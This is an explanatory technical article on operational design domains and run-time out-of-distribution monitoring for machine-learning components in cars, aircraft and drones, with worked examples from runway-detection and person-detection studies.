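# Operating limits and out-of-distribution monitoring for machine learning in safety-critical systems

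## What it means for a learned system to be outside its limits

Developers train a machine-learning model on inputs paired with correct answers, adjusting it until it reproduces most of those answers. The finished model then runs on inputs that nobody has labelled. If conditions change, it may receive inputs it can't handle, and its answers to them often look like any others. In a car, an aircraft or a hospital, such an answer can hurt someone. Engineers therefore specify the conditions in which the system may run, called its operating limits, and add run-time monitors that check for inputs unlike the training data and for other signs of error. Checking for unfamiliar inputs is called out-of-distribution monitoring.

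"Outside its limits" can mean several things. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish them using the example of a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market. The car might meet a Chinese sign, which the detector was not designed to handle. It might meet a European sign so rare that the training images include too few examples for the model to learn it. Or it might meet a sign that the training images cover well but the model still failed to learn, because the developers chose the training settings with the best overall score and those settings left a gap in what the model learned.

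The car may misread all of these signs, but the developers should care why, because the remedies differ. The Chinese sign requires a rule about where the car may drive, and the rare sign requires more training pictures. The unlearned sign probably requires a change to the model or its training, since the training data already included pictures of it.

### Three sets that overlap

The Chinese sign lies outside the operational design domain (ODD), the written set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, under which engineers designed the system to work. Regulators define the term more formally. The rare sign lies at or beyond the edge of the training distribution, the statistical population that supplied the training data. An input that does not come from that population is out-of-distribution (OOD). The unlearned sign is inside both the ODD and the training distribution but outside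 the model scope, the set of inputs on which a given model is correct. The idea of model scope comes from *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022).

Hodge and colleagues call all three signs "OOD", a common usage in the literature that regularly causes confusion. Defining the term by the training distribution alone distinguishes the cases.

People write the ODD, data collection determines the training distribution, and training determines the model scope. Two models with the same ODD and the same data will therefore have different scopes. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that writing down the model scope would require the right answer and the model's answer for every possible input. Nobody can do this, because the model is only useful if some of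 the right answers are unknown.

Membership of one set does not imply membership of another:

| Input | Inside the ODD | From the training distribution | Model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common European sign | yes | yes | yes |
| European sign the model failed to learn | yes | yes | no |
| Rare European sign, misread | yes | barely or no | no |
| Rare European sign, read correctly | yes | barely or no | yes |
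| Chinese sign, misread | no | no | no |
| Training image from outside the ODD | no | yes | either |

People tend to forget that a model can read a rare sign correctly. The sign may resemble a common one closely enough for the model to get it right, which machine-learning researchers call generalisation. This can also happen outside the operational design domain (ODD). For example, China's stop sign is a red octagon like Europe's, so a European detector may well recognise it.

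A training set can include many images from outside the ODD. Dario and colleagues studied a model that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. For their experiment, the ODD was a cone of permitted approaches, with limits on the aircraft's distance, angles of approach and attitude. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 synthetic training images in the public dataset they used (about 64%) fell inside that cone, so they deleted the other 4,344 before training. A model trained on the full set would have been familiar with conditions in which it was not supposed to operate. The researchers also draw the training distribution as a region wholly inside the ODD, because safety authorities recommend collecting data to represent an ODD specified beforehand. This reflects good practice, but they note that in theory the two sets are unrelated.

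*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) requires the architecture around a learned component to ensure that the component's inputs are both inside the operational design domain (ODD) and in-distribution.

The training distribution has no sharp boundary. A sign with three training images does come from the distribution, but with low probability, so someone has to decide how improbable an input must be to count as outside it. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set thresholds for monitors, avoids this ambiguity by defining a monitor's job in terms of the model scope. The monitor should reject the model's wrong answers and accept its right ones, wherever the input came from. The study also notes that a finished model usually gets some of its training inputs wrong, so almost any classifier has cases like the unlearned sign.

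### How inputs become unfamiliar

Covariate shift is a change in how inputs look or how often they occur, while the relation between input and correct answer stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Brightness and contrast change, but a stop sign is still a stop sign. Formally, the distribution p(x) of inputs x changes, but p(y|x), the probability that y is the correct answer given x, does not.

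This shift can cause errors even though the true relation between x and y is unchanged, because the model learned only an approximation of it. Training constrained that approximation where examples were plentiful, and the shift moves the inputs to regions where it is less constrained. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with points from two classes that drift towards the boundary between them. Near the true boundary, a small error in the model's boundary is enough to change the predicted class.

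Semantic shift is a change in what the inputs contain. For example, a highway authority might introduce a sign for a type of vehicle that did not exist when the developers gathered their images. The model would have no category for the sign, however clear the picture. Hodge and colleagues use the term more broadly to include what they call concept shift, where the inputs stay the same but the correct label changes, for instance because new knowledge has changed the definition of a category.

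Real cases are harder to sort into these types than the definitions suggest. Hodge and colleagues list a unit mismatch as a cause of covariate shift, but by their own formula it is a concept shift. In their example, one software module assumes Celsius while the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit. A reading of 30 means a warm day in Celsius but just below freezing in Fahrenheit, so the correct answer for the same input has changed.

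Either type of shift can occur inside or outside the system's ODD. For a model trained only on daytime data, night driving is a covariate shift whether or not the ODD includes it. If the ODD does include night driving, the developers' training data is incomplete; otherwise, the car should not be operating at night.

### Designed conditions "and" sufficient confidence

In August 2020, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed four properties that a system should have if it is to explain its outputs, including "knowledge limits", in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Draft)* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2020). The draft let a system run in the conditions its designers had planned for "or when the system reaches a sufficient confidence in its output", as quoted in the American National Standards Institute's notice *NIST Requests Feedback on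 Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (ANSI, 2020). The final version, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), requires both, limiting operation to "conditions for which it was designed and when it reaches sufficient confidence".

Because the draft principle joins its two tests with "or", passing either one is enough. In the Chinese sign example, the car is outside its ODD, but the principle still allows the answer if the detector gives 98% confidence to a European speed limit. This can happen because a typical classifier divides 100% among the categories it has. If it has no category for Chinese signs and none for "something else", the whole 100% goes to European signs. The resulting number ranks the European candidates against each other but does not measure whether the car is in Europe, which a satellite position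 fix would show immediately.

At least two commenters on the draft saw the problem. Stephanie Tsuei (2020), a UCLA graduate student who also worked on autonomous systems at the aerospace company Northrop Grumman, asked NIST to replace "or" with "and", especially for safety-critical systems. She wrote that machine learning assumes test inputs come from the same distribution as training inputs, and that good results on a different distribution are a coincidence and should require extra testing. She compared this to aircraft certification, which requires extra tests when an off-the-shelf part is used in a way its makers did not design it for. John S. Hyatt proposed that the designed conditions should always apply, and that the system should also either have sufficient confidence or supply a well-calibrated estimate of its uncertainty, meaning one that matches how often the system is right. He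 worried that a flat refusal to answer throws away information, since a person can often act sensibly on "probably A, possibly B".

A model's confidence can help indicate whether an input is unfamiliar. Tsuei's comment cites research in which out-of-distribution inputs generally received lower confidence than familiar ones. Because this is only generally true, confidence is a poor basis for letting a car drive in a country it wasn't designed for.

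A check of operating conditions cannot replace a measure of confidence either. NIST's final text illustrates the two ways of exceeding the limits with a system that classifies birds. A user may submit a picture of an apple, which is outside the system's domain, or a picture of a bird that is inside the domain but too blurry to identify. Dario and colleagues tested a case like the blurry bird with runway images. They added fog, blur and noise to the images but did not change the aircraft's recorded position and attitude. Their ODD required clear weather, but the dataset held no weather information, so their ODD monitor checked only position and attitude and could not detect these changes.

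Requiring both designed conditions and high model confidence does not ensure that an input is within the model's scope. For example, a sign the model has not learned is still inside the operational design domain (ODD) if the ODD includes it, and the model may be confident about it and wrong.

Applying the principle can also mean rejecting a correct answer, and people disagree about whether that is a mistake. Tsuei thinks a lucky success outside the training distribution deserves no credit until someone has tested it. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* counts any rejection of a correct answer as an error. Much of the disagreement depends on when the monitor is judged. Someone grading it afterwards knows which answers were right, but someone deciding in advance whether an aircraft may rely on the output does not, and needs a reason to trust it. Tsuei's position therefore looks right outside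 the ODD. It has a greater drawback inside the ODD, where the system is supposed to work and every needless rejection makes it less useful.

### Scores, thresholds and alarms

A monitor examines a model's inputs, internal values or outputs at run time and accepts or rejects them. Most monitors compute a score, one number per input, and compare it with a threshold that an engineer has set. In the example below, a high score means a strange input, and the monitor rejects everything at or above the threshold. Many papers instead use scores such as confidence, where a low score means a strange input.

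A monitor raises a false alarm when it rejects an input and the condition it should detect is absent. A miss occurs when it accepts an input and the condition is present. Whether a decision is an error therefore depends on whether the monitor is meant to detect OOD inputs or model errors. Rejecting the rare sign that the model read correctly is the right decision for a detector of OOD inputs but a false alarm for a detector of errors. Accepting the unlearned sign is also correct for a detector of OOD inputs, but it is a miss for a detector of errors.

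Here are ten invented inputs, half of them OOD, in order of score:

| Score | Origin | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | OOD | wrong |
| 0.90 | OOD | right |
| 0.80 | OOD | wrong |
| 0.70 | in-distribution | right |
| 0.60 | OOD | wrong |
| 0.50 | in-distribution | right |
| 0.40 | in-distribution | right |
| 0.30 | OOD | wrong |
| 0.20 | in-distribution | wrong |
| 0.10 | in-distribution | right |

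Used as a detector of OOD inputs with a threshold of 0.55, the monitor rejects five inputs. It detects four of the five OOD inputs (80%) and misses the one at 0.30. The input at 0.70 is a false alarm, one out of five (20%). A lower threshold would catch more OOD inputs and raise more false alarms.

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of detections against the share of false alarms for every possible threshold. It is easier to compute as the fraction of pairs, each with one OOD input and one in-distribution input, in which the OOD input has the higher score. Here, five inputs of each kind make 25 pairs. The OOD inputs at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 each score higher than all five in-distribution inputs, the one at 0.60 scores higher than four, and the one at 0.30 scores higher than two, for a total of 21. The AUROC is therefore 21/25, or 0.84.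 A perfect monitor gets 1, and random scores get 0.5 on average.

AUROC averages over thresholds that nobody would use in practice. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, uses a single operating point, but papers define it in two ways. Some count OOD inputs as the positives. FPR95 is then the share of in-distribution inputs that the monitor rejects when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the OOD ones. With only five OOD inputs, reaching 95% means catching all five, which requires a threshold of 0.30. The in-distribution inputs at 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40 become false alarms, so FPR95 is 60%. Other papers count in-distribution inputs as the positives. FPR95 is then the share of OOD inputs that the monitor accepts when it accepts 95% of the in-distribution ones. Accepting all five in-distribution inputs requires a threshold just above 0.70. The monitor then also accepts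 the OOD inputs at 0.60 and 0.30, so FPR95 is 40%. Because the same scores can give different values, a reader comparing figures from two papers has to check which convention each one follows.

Hodge and colleagues recommend writing the requirement for a detector as a maximum false positive rate at a stated true positive rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". That gives developers a target they can test, but neither rate depends on how common OOD inputs are. At a threshold of 0.55, the invented monitor catches 80% of OOD inputs and wrongly rejects 20% of the rest. If one input in a thousand is OOD, it will raise about 200 false alarms for each OOD input.

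With the last column of the table, the same ten scores can be used to measure how well the monitor detects wrong answers instead of OOD inputs. The model was right about the OOD input at 0.90 and wrong about the in-distribution input at 0.20, so those two switch groups. The five wrong answers now score higher than the five right ones in only 14 of the 25 comparisons, and the AUROC drops from 0.84 to 0.56, close to guessing. These numbers are invented, but Guérin and colleagues ran the comparison on popular research datasets and concluded that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety. They also found that ranking monitors by how well they detect OOD inputs does not identify the one that best detects errors.

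## Writing down the conditions a system is designed for

A monitor can check operating conditions only after someone has written them down. The car industry formalised this first. J3016, a taxonomy of driving automation from the engineering standards body SAE International, defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions in which a driving automation system is specifically designed to function. These include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and any traffic or road features that must be present or absent.

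That definition leaves open which conditions to list. ISO (2023), the International Organization for Standardization, published a vocabulary for the purpose in its standard ISO 34503, which has three groups of attributes:

| Group | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Things that stay in place | Lanes, road surface, signs, junctions, traffic lights |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, atmosphere and connectivity | Rainfall, wind, airborne particles, illumination |
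| Dynamic elements | Things that move | Other road users, the automated vehicle itself |

A traffic light counts as scenery even though it changes, because it stays in one place. The standard mainly concerns vehicles that drive themselves only under some conditions. A vehicle that could drive itself anywhere would have an unlimited operational design domain (ODD).

ISO also distinguishes the ODD, which describes the vehicle, from the target operational domain, which describes the place where someone wants to use it. Suppose a town wants a driverless shuttle on a riverside road that floods twice a year, and the manufacturer's ODD excludes standing water. The flooded road is in the target domain but outside the ODD, so the shuttle needs a safe way to stop when the water rises. ISO expects gaps like this in every real deployment because no ODD definition will cover everything that happens in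 the target domain. It therefore wants developers to give the vehicle a fallback for crossing the ODD boundary and to define that boundary objectively, for example by replacing "no heavy rain" with a limit in millimetres per hour that a sensor can measure.

### From the whole aircraft to its learned component

Aviation borrowed the term "operational design domain" (ODD) and narrowed it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines two domains in its *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. The operational domain (OD) is the set of conditions under which a whole system should work, and the ODD applies only to the learned component inside it. For a landing aid, the whole system includes the cameras, displays and ordinary software. ISO uses "operational domain" for any set of operating conditions, so the phrase means different things in the two industries.

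Aircraft designers record operating conditions for the whole product, but those records lack the detail needed to collect training data, so EASA added the operational design domain (ODD). "Daylight" may be enough for a pilot's manual, but a camera-based model also depends on brightness, contrast and the blur that vibration causes. The ODD includes these extra parameters and specifies how values are distributed within each range, since a dataset that covers the right extremes can still have too few ordinary cases.

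Developers first describe who will use the system and for what in the concept of operations. They derive the OD from that, refine the OD into the ODD, and collect data to match the ODD. EASA wants them to trace each ODD parameter back to a corresponding OD parameter where one exists. If two teams wrote the OD and ODD independently, the aircraft could be allowed to fly in conditions that nobody had considered when gathering the images.

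The ODD can be narrower than the OD, for instance with stricter weather limits, if the model performs well enough only in part of the OD. The rest of the system must then handle the remaining conditions without the model. In exceptional cases, the ODD range for a parameter can be wider than the OD range, to improve the model's performance. For example, a developer might train on approaches slightly steeper than any the aircraft will fly, so that the steepest permitted approach isn't at the edge of the training data.

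EASA is basing its formal rules on this guidance and opened a first proposal for consultation in November 2025, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025). *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, proposes a tabular format for both domains because EASA offers no further guidance on defining them.

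### The operating conditions of a runway detector

The runway detector that Dario and colleagues studied has an ODD short enough to give in full. Six of its limits describe the aircraft's position relative to the runway and its attitude, meaning the way it is tilted and pointed:

| Parameter | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 m to 5.6 km) |
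| Vertical path angle | −2.2° to −3.8° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

These ranges make up the "generic landing approach cone". The runway must also have distinctive markings, such as a centreline, and be fully visible in the image. The aircraft must be inside the cone of exactly one runway, and it must be landing in clear daylight without fog, rain or other bad weather.

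The rule about one runway can exclude the early part of a normal approach. Suppose two parallel runways are 300 m apart, with their ends level, and an aircraft is lined up with the left one. At 3 nautical miles, the right runway is only about 3° off to the side, so the aircraft is in both cones and therefore outside the ODD. The angle grows as the aircraft gets closer and passes 4° at about 2.3 nautical miles, where the aircraft enters the ODD if it meets the other conditions.

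Researchers made the LARD dataset, a public collection of runway images, for this task, and earlier work had examined how well it represented the specified ODD. Yet, as the previous section described, only 7,868 of its 12,212 training images (64%) were inside the cone, a condition checked with six numbers. Dario and colleagues say this illustrates how hard it is to use one definition of an ODD consistently.

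The 64% figure is also an upper limit on the share that met the whole specification. LARD has no weather information, so the researchers checked only the six ranges, and an image inside the cone could still break another rule. A developer who wants to check data against a specification therefore has to decide what to record about each image before collecting it.

Deleting the images outside the cone could not fill gaps inside it, and the remaining images showed only 27 runways. The researchers used 22 runways for training and kept five for validation. They split the data by runway because images of the same runway are too similar to count as independent. The model learned the condition "runways with distinctive markings" from 6,410 images of 22 runways. The number of runways shows better than the number of images how well the data cover that condition.

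Deletion may not be the best choice. Under EASA's approach, a developer could set the component's ranges slightly wider than the cone and keep the images that fall just outside it. The developer would record and justify that decision about the specification in advance, whereas the original dataset included those images without any such decision.

### Why separate ranges are not enough

A list of ranges allows every combination of values within them, but real conditions rarely include every combination. For example, whether the whole runway fits in the picture depends on distance, lateral angle and yaw together. With a yaw of 10°, the runway might fit from far away but not from close in. The close-in case would then break the visibility rule even though each value is within its permitted range.

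Boxes also become very large as parameters are added. If an engineer divides each of the six runway parameters into ten steps, there are a million combinations, and the 7,868 images could cover at most 0.8% of them. With three steps per parameter, there are 729 combinations, or almost eleven images for each on average. But the images may not be spread evenly, and the runway may look very different within a single step, since each covers a third of its parameter's range.

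Some of the empty combinations never occur in operation. An engineer can leave those out, although a faulty sensor might still report one. Others do occur, but nobody collected data on them, so the model's behaviour there is unknown. The ranges alone don't show which kind a combination is. EASA's definition partly solves this by letting the range of one parameter depend on the value of another, but someone still has to know about the dependency to write it down.

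### Describing an ODD through its data

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to find such problems. The method starts with a list of three types of parameters: the environment, the aircraft's operation, and the health of its systems, such as whether a sensor has failed. It then classifies data points by where they lie relative to the resulting operational design domain and how they came to be there.

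The worked example is a learned component for take-off, designed for speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Points inside these ranges are "nominal". An "edge case" has exactly one parameter at an extreme value, and a "corner case" has two or more. Corner cases can be infeasible. For example, Mach 0 at 15,000 feet would require an aircraft to be standing on a runway at that height, and no such runway exists. The operational design domain (ODD) therefore has to exclude that combination, even though both values are within range.

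In the same example, the model's ODD is narrower than that of the component around it. The model's ODD starts at sea level because there is too little data on take-offs below sea level to train on, so the component has to handle the lower airports in some other way. An ODD can also turn out to be too small in service. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so either the designers meant to exclude them or a requirement is missing.

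Two of the categories describe points that look nominal but aren't. An "inlier" falls inside the ODD because of a data error, such as a scaling mistake that turns 20,000 feet into 2,000. A "novelty" falls inside only because the ODD lacks a parameter. In the example, the engineers specified speed and altitude but not air temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number on a hot day. A model trained in cooler conditions can receive a speed and altitude within the ODD and still give an output suited to cooler air.

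Novelties are the hardest category for a monitor to detect. Kaakai and colleagues point out that if engineers could detect them at run time, they would already have put the relevant feature in the ODD. A check on the model's output may catch some, if the output falls outside its plausible range. Engineers discover the others in testing or in service, and then add the missing parameter to the ODD. An ODD is therefore limited by its choice of parameters. If it omits temperature, for example, more data on speed and altitude will not reveal the omission unless someone compares the model's outputs with reality.

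The method assumes that engineers can name the relevant parameters and set sensible limits on them. The evidence for it is thin, so it is better understood as a careful vocabulary than as a tested procedure. Kaakai and colleagues illustrate it on an invented flight envelope and say that its validation rests largely on agreement within the industry committee that developed it, and eventually on endorsement by regulators. When the paper appeared, practitioners were applying the method to real systems, including collision avoidance.

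### Building an ODD from recorded data

Where nobody can write down the dependencies between parameters, it may be possible to recover them from records of past operation. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each recorded situation as a point and put a smooth bump, called a kernel, around it. With one parameter, the bump around record xᵢ is

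αᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2σᵢ²),

which is 1 at the record itself and falls towards 0 with distance. The width σᵢ determines how quickly it falls. The method then combines all N bumps into one score:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

If two records contribute 0.5 and 0.4 at some point and the rest contribute nothing, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. A condition counts as inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold.

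The widths of the bumps come from the spacing of the records. With 1,000 records of a single parameter, a bump in a very dense area has a width of about 2.6 times the median distance from a record to its nearest neighbour, enough to bridge the gaps between neighbours. A record whose nearest neighbour is 5 times the median distance away gets a width of only about 0.2 times the median, so an isolated record adds little territory to the ODD.

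To set the threshold, the developer holds back some of the records and chooses what share of valid conditions the ODD may wrongly exclude, say 10%. The developer then picks a threshold that excludes no more than that share of the held-back records. If the developer also has records of conditions known to be outside the ODD, the method narrows the bumps that reach them until each of those records scores below a set limit.

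All this assumes that the labels are right and that future conditions come from the same process as the recorded ones. It also assumes that the parameters vary independently within a small neighbourhood, so correlations appear only in the overall pattern of points.

Christensen and colleagues first tested the method on artificial ODDs whose true shape they knew. They compared it with the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the records. They scored each method by dividing the area shared by the estimated and true regions by the total area the two regions cover. On a banana-shaped ODD, the kernel method scored 0.775 and the hull 0.338. On a ring, the hull scored slightly higher, 0.898 against 0.892, but it wrongly included the hole, while the kernel method's errors were mostly in a thin band around the boundary. Established statistical methods for outlining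 a cloud of points ranked conditions about as well as the kernel method. The kernel method's main advantage is that the same records always produce the same region, whatever order they arrive in, so a certifier can reproduce the result more easily.

Performance was less reliable with more parameters. At a fixed threshold, the region depended heavily on the bump width. In a sparse test with five parameters and a threshold of 0.5, the default width gave an overlap of at most 0.029, while a narrower width reached 0.591. Calibrating the threshold on held-back records did keep the share of wrongly excluded conditions on target.

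The researchers also tested the method on data from two experimental aircraft collision-avoidance systems whose true ODDs were known. There were 622,110 recorded states for the system that advises on vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for the horizontal one. Over 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted were inside the ODD. But with a 10% exclusion budget, it recognised only 59% of the valid conditions for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one. It missed more than 10% because the budget applies only to new conditions that resemble the records, and large parts of the ODD had no records. This illustrates the problem with separate ranges, which can permit many conditions that the data does not cover.

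A more basic limit is that the method finds where data are dense, which may not be where operation is safe. The researchers acknowledge that the ODD includes unsafe conditions that appear in the records and leaves out valid ones that don't. They present the result as one piece of evidence to support expert judgement.

Deriving an ODD from data also risks circularity. If someone had built the runway detector's ODD from the LARD training images, the 4,344 images outside the landing cone would have helped to define it, and nearly the whole dataset would have passed. The 64% finding was possible only because people wrote the specification separately from the data. A data-derived ODD is therefore most useful for comparison with one written by experts. If the experts' ODD covers conditions that the data don't, the developer may need more data. If the data extend beyond the experts' ODD, either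 the specification or the dataset needs an explanation.

### When the conditions resist specification

One objection to writing down a system's design conditions is that engineers often use machine learning because they can't specify a task completely, and a model can learn from examples instead. If they could list all the conditions that matter, they might not need a learned component. Dario and colleagues raise this difficulty themselves.

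They reply that operating conditions can still be specified for the whole system, through variables such as position, speed and weather. This works well for the runway detector. Nobody can write rules that pick out a runway from pixel values, which is why the detector is a neural network. But the conditions in which it should run can be described in half a page, and instruments other than the camera can measure most of them.

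The reply is weaker for a vehicle on a city street. Many of the important conditions there are dynamic elements in ISO's sense, such as cyclists and road workers, and the vehicle usually detects them with the same kind of perception whose limits the ODD is supposed to describe. An ODD that excludes roadworks is of little use if the vehicle fails to recognise them. Even for the runway detector, the system-level conditions don't directly cover glare or an unusual surface colour. EASA concedes that some parameters, especially in computer vision, need to be defined by their meaning because a numerical range is not adequate.

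Data-driven methods address a different part of the objection. They can recover complicated relations between recorded parameters, but they can't supply a parameter that nobody thought of. The only available response to that problem is to treat the ODD as provisional, revise it after tests and incidents, and design the system on the assumption that it will sometimes meet conditions the document does not cover. The objection therefore rules out a complete ODD, but an incomplete one is still worth having, since a rule that keeps the runway detector out of fog is useful even if the list of hazards has gaps.

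### Models trained for no particular use

The specification is harder to connect to the data for general-purpose models, such as large language models. One company trains the model on a huge collection of material, and others deploy it for purposes the developer may never have considered. A deployer usually doesn't know the training distribution, so it can't repeat the LARD exercise of counting how many examples fall inside the intended conditions. EASA's guidance expects applicants to be able to determine where their data came from, which such a deployer generally can't do.

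The use can still be specified. A hospital that wants a language model to draft discharge letters can state which departments may use the model, in which languages, from what kinds of patient record, and who must read a draft before it is sent. EASA's concept of operations also starts by describing the users, their tasks and the situations in which they will work, including those where the system performs badly. The hospital can use its description to assemble its own test cases and measure how often the drafts are wrong. If it then extends the system to children's records, it knows that its tests no longer apply, even though it doesn't know how many such records were in the training data.

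## Keeping a system inside those conditions while it runs

A written operational design domain (ODD) affects a running system only if something compares it with the current conditions. An ODD monitor is a program that makes this comparison, usually several times a second, and rejects the learned component's output when a condition in the ODD no longer holds. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) built one for a drone that uses a camera to detect people on a landing pad. An air taxi could use the same kind of system to avoid landing on someone.

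In *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, Torens, Gupta and colleagues give the person detector's ODD as an altitude of 20 to 50 m, a speed of up to 10 m/s, and pitch and roll angles of no more than 10° either way. The developers recorded the training images under these conditions. People look too small in images taken from higher up and too big in those taken from lower down. Flying faster can blur the image, and tilting the aircraft changes the perspective.

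### From a written condition to an alarm

Engineers first have to turn each condition into something the system can measure. For example, the ODD limits the drone's height above the ground, but its autopilot logs height above sea level, in millimetres. Torens and colleagues describe one solution, which is to convert the units and add a fixed offset to the limits. In their example, the limits of 20 and 50 m become 200 and 230 m, which implies ground about 180 m above sea level. A fixed offset works over a flat airfield, but if the ground rises by 15 m, a drone that appears to be at 30 m is really at 15 m, below the ODD's lower limit, and the monitor raises no alarm. For their flight tests, the DLR researchers instead loaded a terrain map and subtracted the ground elevation at the drone's current position.

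The rest of the conversion is mostly automatic. An engineer describes the ODD in a graphical tool, which exports it as a text file, and a script turns every limit in the file into a rule in RTLola, a language for checking streams of data. Someone still has to match each ODD parameter to the right log column by hand. If they pick the wrong column, the monitor will run normally but check the wrong quantity.

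For vaguer conditions such as "light rain", Torens and colleagues point to an existing ODD language that lets an engineer combine limits on droplet size and rainfall rate. The same language can describe a cobbled road, but a sensor that distinguishes cobblestones from concrete may be hard to find.

The monitor's sensors should also be independent of the model. The DLR monitor takes position, speed and attitude from a flight controller, so a dirty lens or a strange scene can't affect those checks. If it estimated altitude from the size of objects in the camera image, one bad image could cause errors in both the detector and the monitor. The independence was only partial because the detector and its monitors ran on the same onboard computer, and a crash would have stopped them all. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger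 and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that they left out the separate hardware that certification would require.

The limits also need a margin. The DLR file puts warning limits at 25 and 45 m, inside the hard limits of 20 and 50 m. The gap has to cover both sensor error and reaction time. A drone climbing at 2 m/s takes 2.5 seconds to rise from the warning at 45 m to the limit at 50 m. If its altitude reading is 3 m too low, the warning comes at a true height of 48 m and leaves only one second. Widening the margins from 5 m to 10 m would allow for more error and a slower reaction, but it would cut the warning-free part of the ODD's 30 m altitude range from 20 m to 10 m.

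A fixed margin also treats a drone hovering at 46 m like one climbing quickly through 46 m. It is better to predict when the system will leave the ODD and compare that with the time needed to respond. For a drone flying towards a geofence, a virtual boundary on the map, the warning distance is

d = vt + v²/2a,

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the braking deceleration. With a reaction time of 2 seconds and braking at 2.5 m/s², a drone at 10 m/s needs a warning 40 m before the fence, and one at 5 m/s needs only 15 m. This works for conditions that change smoothly. It doesn't help much with a sudden downpour, unless a forecast or a weather radar gives some notice.

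Finally, the monitor has to combine its checks. The DLR system has a "safety switch" that accepts the detector's output only if every ODD check and a separate check on the image pass. This is cautious, but each added check can raise the overall false alarm rate. If five checks each wrongly reject 2% of inputs, independently of each other, the combined monitor wrongly rejects 1 − 0.98⁵, or almost 10%.

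A noisy reading near a limit can also switch the output on and off repeatedly, which engineers call chattering. A common fix is to set different limits for rejecting the output and accepting it again. For example, the monitor might reject the output above 50 m and accept it again only once the drone drops below 45 m.

### Conditions that have no sensor

Torens and colleagues argue that if no sensor on board can measure a condition of the ODD, the system can't determine whether it is inside the ODD, so it can't safely use the learned component. The same applies when a sensor fails. A rule that rejects the output when the altitude exceeds 50 m will never trigger if no altitude reading arrives, so the monitor needs another rule that treats a missing reading as a violation.

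Applied literally, this would stop many systems from operating, because most ODDs include a condition that is hard to measure. The DLR project itself required daylight and good weather, but its ODD monitor checked neither. The team could choose when to fly. An operator who needs to fly or drive on most days needs another way to check these conditions, such as buying weather data or asking a person to judge.

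Another option is to measure something that usually accompanies the condition. The DLR geofence served partly this purpose. Torens and colleagues drew it around a small area of an airfield, where they could assume a plain and consistent background. Beyond the airfield, the images would include trees, streets, cars and houses. Checking the drone's position was therefore an indirect way to check what would appear in its images. This works only while the background inside the fence stays plain, and a few cars parked on the airfield could change it without the drone leaving the fence.

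### Flight tests of the DLR monitor

The DLR researchers tested the system in October 2022 at a drone test centre near Cochstedt in Germany, using a six-rotor drone in place of the air taxi and mannequins in place of people. The drone flew the same waypoints twelve times, and on six of those flights the researchers deliberately broke at least one limit. For the last flight, they stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera.

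| Flight | What the researchers changed | Limit broken |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Speed of 15 m/s | Speed |
| 5 | Altitude of 80 m | Altitude |
| 6 | Altitude of 10 m | Altitude |
| 9 and 10 | Camera tilted 45° forward, then backward | Camera angle |
| 11 | Speed of 15 m/s at an altitude of 15 m | Speed and altitude |
| 12 | Tape over the lens | None |

The ODD monitor had four sub-monitors, for altitude, speed, camera angle and position. The position monitor used four overlapping geofences, one for each part of the mission, and reported whether the drone was inside, near the edge or outside. The researchers also checked the drone against a "tube" around its planned route and timed its arrival at each waypoint. A late arrival can be an early sign of trouble while the drone is still inside every other limit. In the recorded flight, the timer showed that the drone took too long to reach waypoint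 4 and never came close enough to waypoint 9 to count as having reached it.

The flights produced 6,993 images. The researchers picked 587 at random and marked the people in them by hand, 684 in total. They then measured the detector's precision, the share of its detections that were real people, and its recall, the share of the people that it found:

| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
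| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Inside the ODD only | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The detector missed about half of the people overall but only about one in eight inside the ODD. This supports the idea that a simple check on altitude, speed and angle can remove many of the images that a detector handles badly.

The size of the improvement is less informative, because it depends on how many flights the researchers chose to make outside the ODD. If they had flown all twelve inside it, the monitor would have had nothing to remove. The flights also don't show whether the limits are in the right place. The steepest camera angle inside the ODD was 10° and the next one tested was 45°, so the detector might still work well at 20° or already fail at 12°.

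Missing one person in eight is also a lot for a system that decides whether to land. The drone can hover and examine many frames, which helps if the misses are random, but less if the detector keeps missing the same person, for instance because of their clothing.

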